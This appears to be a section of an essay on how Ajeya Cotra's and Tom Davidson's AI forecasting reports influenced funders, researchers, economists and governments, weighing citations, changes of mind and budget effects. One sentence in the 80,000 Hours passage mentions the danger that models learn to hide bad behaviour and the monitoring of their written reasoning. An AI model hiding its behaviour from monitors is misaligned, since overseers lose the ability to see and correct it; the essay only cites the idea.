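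Beckstead's praise was very high, but he didn't say that any of the reports had changed his mind. He wrote that he had believed "for a long time" both that computers would eventually match brains and that priors like Davidson's were natural. He didn't adopt Cotra's forecast or Davidson's. His 20% by 2043 falls between theirs, which are about 33% for Cotra and 9% for Davidson's first report if you draw straight lines between their published figures. He described a curve that starts about twice as high as it ends in 2100, and a yearly chance that falls steadily from about 1% to 0.5% gives both of his figures.

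He had also worked at Open Philanthropy, so he was not an independent reader, and he explained that he cited its reports so heavily partly because he knew them well. The Future Fund's interest therefore reflects a former colleague's respect for the reports, and is weaker evidence than the same praise from a funder with no connection to Open Philanthropy.

The thresholds are more informative because they show how large a change in a forecast a funder thought should alter its plans. Beckstead wanted large changes because they "would have much clearer consequences for our work". For 2043, the probability had to halve or more than double. By that standard, the step from Karnofsky's 10% to Cotra's 12–15% was too small to matter. Even replacing Beckstead's 20% with Cotra's whole curve would have kept the probability between the two thresholds.

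The takeoff report could have crossed the fund's upper threshold of 45%, because Davidson's simulations gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2043. If the earlier worked example used 2043 instead of 2036, raising the probability from 20% to 45% would increase the best budget by 80%. But the prize only covered work published between the announcement and 23 December 2022, and Davidson published a month later. By then the fund no longer existed, and Beckstead had added a note that it would probably never pay the prizes.

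The Future Fund therefore counts as a funder that cited the reports and promised to change its decisions, though nobody had time to test that promise. The reports may have influenced the fund's earlier AI grants, but Beckstead's announcement didn't connect any grant to the reports.

### Other funders and advisers

80,000 Hours gave the reports a larger audience by interviewing both Cotra and Davidson. Its 2025 interview with Cotra introduced her as "very influential in AI circles" for her work on timelines, evaluations and threat modelling. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, then listed ideas she had been early to discuss, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and the danger that models learn to hide bad behaviour, but he didn't include her forecast. The introduction is evidence of her reputation, though it came from a charity whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy. New career advice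 that 80,000 Hours attributed to one of the reports would be evidence that the report changed a decision.

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* described Cotra's report as "likely to affect millions of dollars in funding". Scott Alexander inferred this from the size of Open Philanthropy's budget, so his remark is not a record of any grant.

Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also direct money to AI safety, and the same care would be needed with them. A grant memo in which staff wrote that they had increased a grant, or chosen a faster project, because of Cotra's or Davidson's forecast would be much stronger evidence of influence than a citation of Cotra in a reading list or research report.

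### Researchers who changed Cotra's numbers

Daniel Kokotajlo has given the clearest account of a report changing an outside researcher's mind. In a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he recalled considering each input in Cotra's spreadsheet and replacing the ones he disagreed with, which gave him a median of about 2030 instead of about 2050. Another participant remembered him presenting an argument for ten-year timelines in 2022 and saying that he stood on Cotra's shoulders, and Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw it that way.

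The simplified company from the earlier section shows how the same model can give such an early date. In 2025 it spends $1 billion on a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At Cotra's growth rates, effective compute increases about 90-fold by 2030, to roughly 10²⁸ FLOP. A researcher who keeps those rates can get a date that early only by believing that 10²⁸ FLOP is enough. That is the median of the lifetime anchor, which Cotra gave a weight of only 5%. If effective compute instead grows 12-fold a year, the company reaches about 2.5 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2030, so the requirement can be 2,500 times larger. Kokotajlo thought that Cotra had set the requirement too high and worried that it would fall faster than she expected, and both changes lead to earlier dates.

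The same model can give 2030 or 2050 depending on the inputs, so one participant asked why people don't admit that they start with an intuition and choose inputs to match it. Kokotajlo replied that he thought playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe, and said that intuition still played a central role in his own modelling.

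Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted the connection for a different reason. He told Kokotajlo that his later models were "obviously not building on Cotra's thing" and found it odd that Kokotajlo credited her. Habryka didn't explain further, but there is a reasonable case for his view. By one critic's account, Kokotajlo dropped the biological comparisons and used his own estimates of the computation needed, which is the hardest part of the forecast. That leaves the framework of estimating when growing effective compute will meet a requirement.

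Kokotajlo and Habryka may disagree mainly about what counts as building on a report. Kokotajlo is better placed to know what changed his mind in 2020 or soon after, but Habryka could still be right that little of the content of Cotra's report remains in Kokotajlo's later work. Either way, the report made Kokotajlo expect AI about 20 years earlier than Cotra did.

*Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* began in much the same way. Its author collected objections to Cotra's report, adapted her model to reflect them and arrived at an earlier date. The author insisted that the objections came first and that the post would have argued for a later date if they had supported one. This is another case of someone borrowing a method and, if we accept the author's account, changing their mind. The author had intended to enter the Future Fund's competition, so the prize encouraged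 at least one person to examine Cotra's inputs even though it never paid out. By December 2023 the author's median had moved to 2030 or earlier, much sooner than the adapted model had suggested.

Other people used the model to compare forecasters. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* compared Cotra's inputs with answers from a forecasting tournament. Of the inputs the tournament covered, growth in spending on computation made by far the most obvious difference to the dates. If the superforecasters' 2022 estimates came from the same tournament, this is because they expected spending to double only about every eight years after 2024, while Cotra assumed every two. The post also warned against reading too much into the comparison for algorithms, since the forecasters had only answered questions about image recognition up to 2030.

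These researchers didn't need to accept Cotra's date to find her model useful. They could use it to trace a disagreement to a particular number, as Cotra had hoped. But learning more about each other's views may not have changed what they did.

Rohin Shah, for example, wrote that, if forced to give an opinion on timelines, he was most influenced by the research that descends from Cotra's report and by METR's measurements of the tasks AI can do. He added that timelines are "not particularly important for technical work" beyond the fact that AI could come soon, which suggests that this influence on his beliefs would barely affect his research.

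### From the takeoff model to AI 2027 and Forethought

In 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. Kokotajlo wrote that his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, inspired the whole project, and that he saw *AI 2027* as a way to finish that story. Davidson's takeoff report is about the same feedback loop, but Davidson did not yet have a working takeoff model when Kokotajlo published the 2021 scenario.

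The timelines and takeoff model that Kokotajlo's group released later in 2025 is better evidence of borrowing, because its documentation traces part of the method through Davidson to Cotra. The group also uses the idea of a time horizon. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that AI would need to handle tasks lasting between a few weeks and a few months before it could seriously improve itself. Alexander credits Cotra's report with introducing the concept, but METR uses the term for something different, so the term has spread further than her method.

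Davidson continued his research at Forethought. In her 2025 interview, Cotra recommended his essay *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which divides the takeoff report's feedback loop into parts. AI improving software is one part, but AI also depends on chips, the factories that make them, the machines in those factories, and the raw materials for all of these. Software could therefore improve rapidly years before AI can expand its own hardware without people.

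Another Forethought paper is a proposal for how AI companies' safety policies could account for AI accelerating AI research. It applies the argument more directly to company decisions, but we would need a company's policy, or an explanation from the staff who wrote it, to show that anyone adopted the idea because of Davidson.

Much of this continuity comes from Davidson himself, who kept developing his idea at a new organisation. The idea has lasted, but his continued work on it isn't evidence that it persuaded independent researchers.

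Epoch AI's staff programmed the takeoff model, and their later data let Crox correct it. The influence went both ways, since the reports showed which growth rates mattered to a forecast and Epoch AI's measurements showed that some of the reports' rates were wrong. This doesn't establish that Epoch AI collected the data in response to Cotra or Davidson, because anyone who follows the AI industry has reason to measure how fast computation is growing.

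### The growth report among economists

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments on both sides, discusses Davidson's growth report and gives his definition of explosive growth. It uses a similar standard itself, growth about ten times as fast as is typical today. Its three arguments for explosive growth all assume that AI can substitute for workers and that the economy can keep building more of it, which was also central to Davidson's case. But economists had studied that mechanism before him, and the review also discusses a 2020 survey of growth models by Trammell and Korinek, so the shared argument can't be credited to Davidson alone.

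The review also misstates Davidson's result. It reports a 30% chance of explosive growth this century *if* sufficiently advanced AI is developed, but his 30% already accounted for the possibility that such AI would not arrive in time. His probability given that it did was about 60%. Readers who relied on the review would think he was much more doubtful about AI's economic effects than he was.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Davidson's growth report for the possibility of a strong acceleration, and his takeoff report for the idea of an economy that no longer needs human input. It also lists 2040 as the date from Cotra's biological anchors model, among forecasts that run from 2027 to 2047, a range that would be the same without her date. The paper's milestone is AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Cotra gave the 2040 date in 2022, but for a less demanding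 milestone.

Davidson's later work has become part of academic research on the subject. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites at least seven works that he wrote or co-wrote, one of them with the economist Anton Korinek. It also cites the study by Bloom and colleagues that was the source of the pessimistic value of φ in the growth report. Two models that draw on that study could easily be similar even if neither author had read the other's work.

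The report has not ended the disagreement about growth. Wiblin told Cotra that people's estimates of AI's effect differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and that people kept their estimates even after explaining their reasons to one another. Cotra thought one side relied on steady recent growth and the other on long-run acceleration, the two historical patterns that Davidson had weighed in 2021.

She also described a 2024 panel of ten people, mostly investors and technologists. Seven said that AI able to do everything people can do was more likely than not by 2030, yet eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she questioned some of them, they switched to a weaker definition of general intelligence. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that belief in early dates had spread much further than Davidson's argument about what would follow.

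### What would show influence on governments

Officials could read forecasts of advanced AI before Open Philanthropy published its own. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* pointed to a 2017 report from Finland's foreign ministry, written with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the commenter, it mentioned a 50% chance of general intelligence before 2040, an earlier date than Cotra's report gave three years later. So a later government document that warns of advanced AI within decades isn't evidence of Cotra's influence unless it names her.

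The *International AI Safety Report*, which independent experts write with the backing of many governments, is an obvious place to look for citations. If the experts cited Davidson for the claim that AI might accelerate AI research, they would be passing his argument to governments, but they might cite him only as one of several forecasters, perhaps without agreeing with him. Showing that his forecast changed a government's decision would require a document, such as an impact assessment, in which the government relies on the forecast to explain a rule or a budget.

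Rules that use training compute are weak evidence of the reports' influence. Cotra and Davidson measured AI in FLOP, but engineers already used this unit. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That number doesn't resemble any of Cotra's. It is a thousand times smaller than the median of her lowest anchor and about three billion times smaller than her medium-horizon median. Lawmakers can also single out today's largest models without knowing how much computation a transformative one would take.

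Research on what AI can do now has a clearer route to officials. Wiblin said that policy circles read METR's evaluations very widely, and Cotra had drawn attention to that research early. If her work reached governments this way, it was through interest in measuring what AI can do, not through the date her report forecast.

### Could outside influence have raised AI safety spending?

The cases with the strongest evidence are all about research and beliefs:

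| Who used the reports | Report | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | The first three | Citation, with a promise to change grants if persuaded |
| Kokotajlo | Biological anchors | Stated change of mind |
| *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* | Biological anchors | Stated change of mind |
| Shah | Biological anchors and its successors | Stated influence on his views |
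| *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* | Biological anchors | Borrowed method |
| Crox and Epoch AI | Takeoff speeds | Borrowed method |
| *Explosive growth from AI automation* | Explosive growth | Citation |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | Explosive growth, takeoff speeds and Cotra's 2022 update | Citation |

These people could still have affected Open Philanthropy's budget later by influencing expert opinion. Cotra's model helped convince Kokotajlo that AI might arrive around 2030, and he and others argued publicly for early dates. In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave experts' shorter timelines as one reason to spend faster. Oehlsen wrote there that people who had taken short timelines seriously were "looking increasingly correct".

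Direct testimony supports the first and last steps, but no comparable evidence connects them. Oehlsen didn't name the experts, and they could have changed their minds for the same reasons she gave for changing hers. In that case, Kokotajlo was right early, and others came to agree with him because they watched AI improve.

In one case this route failed. Kokotajlo, an outsider with a corrected version of Cotra's model, argued with Karnofsky about timelines but evidently did not persuade him while Karnofsky still controlled Open Philanthropy's AI budget. In 2025, years later, after he had left Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that he now thought Kokotajlo had been "more correct in that exchange".

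Open Philanthropy also paid for outside criticism of its forecasts. Open Philanthropy (2023) called its essay contest the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's competition, and hoped that people who had started entries for that competition would publish them. It offered $225,000 for six essays, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's largest prize. The winning essays leaned towards later dates or lower risk, so they would have been a reason to spend less, or spend more slowly, if they had persuaded anyone.

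The reports may have had a larger effect by bringing people into the field. Suppose Cotra's report persuaded 20 researchers to work on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy paid $200,000 a year to support each of them. Spending would rise by $4 million a year, about as much as her forecast directly implied in the earlier example, and the increase would be just as hard to see in the yearly totals. Grantees' applications, or a survey of what first drew them to the subject, could show whether this happened.

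The reports could even have reduced Open Philanthropy's own spending on AI safety, if they persuaded other funders to pay for projects that it would otherwise have supported. Its records would then show a smaller budget, even though the field had more money in total.
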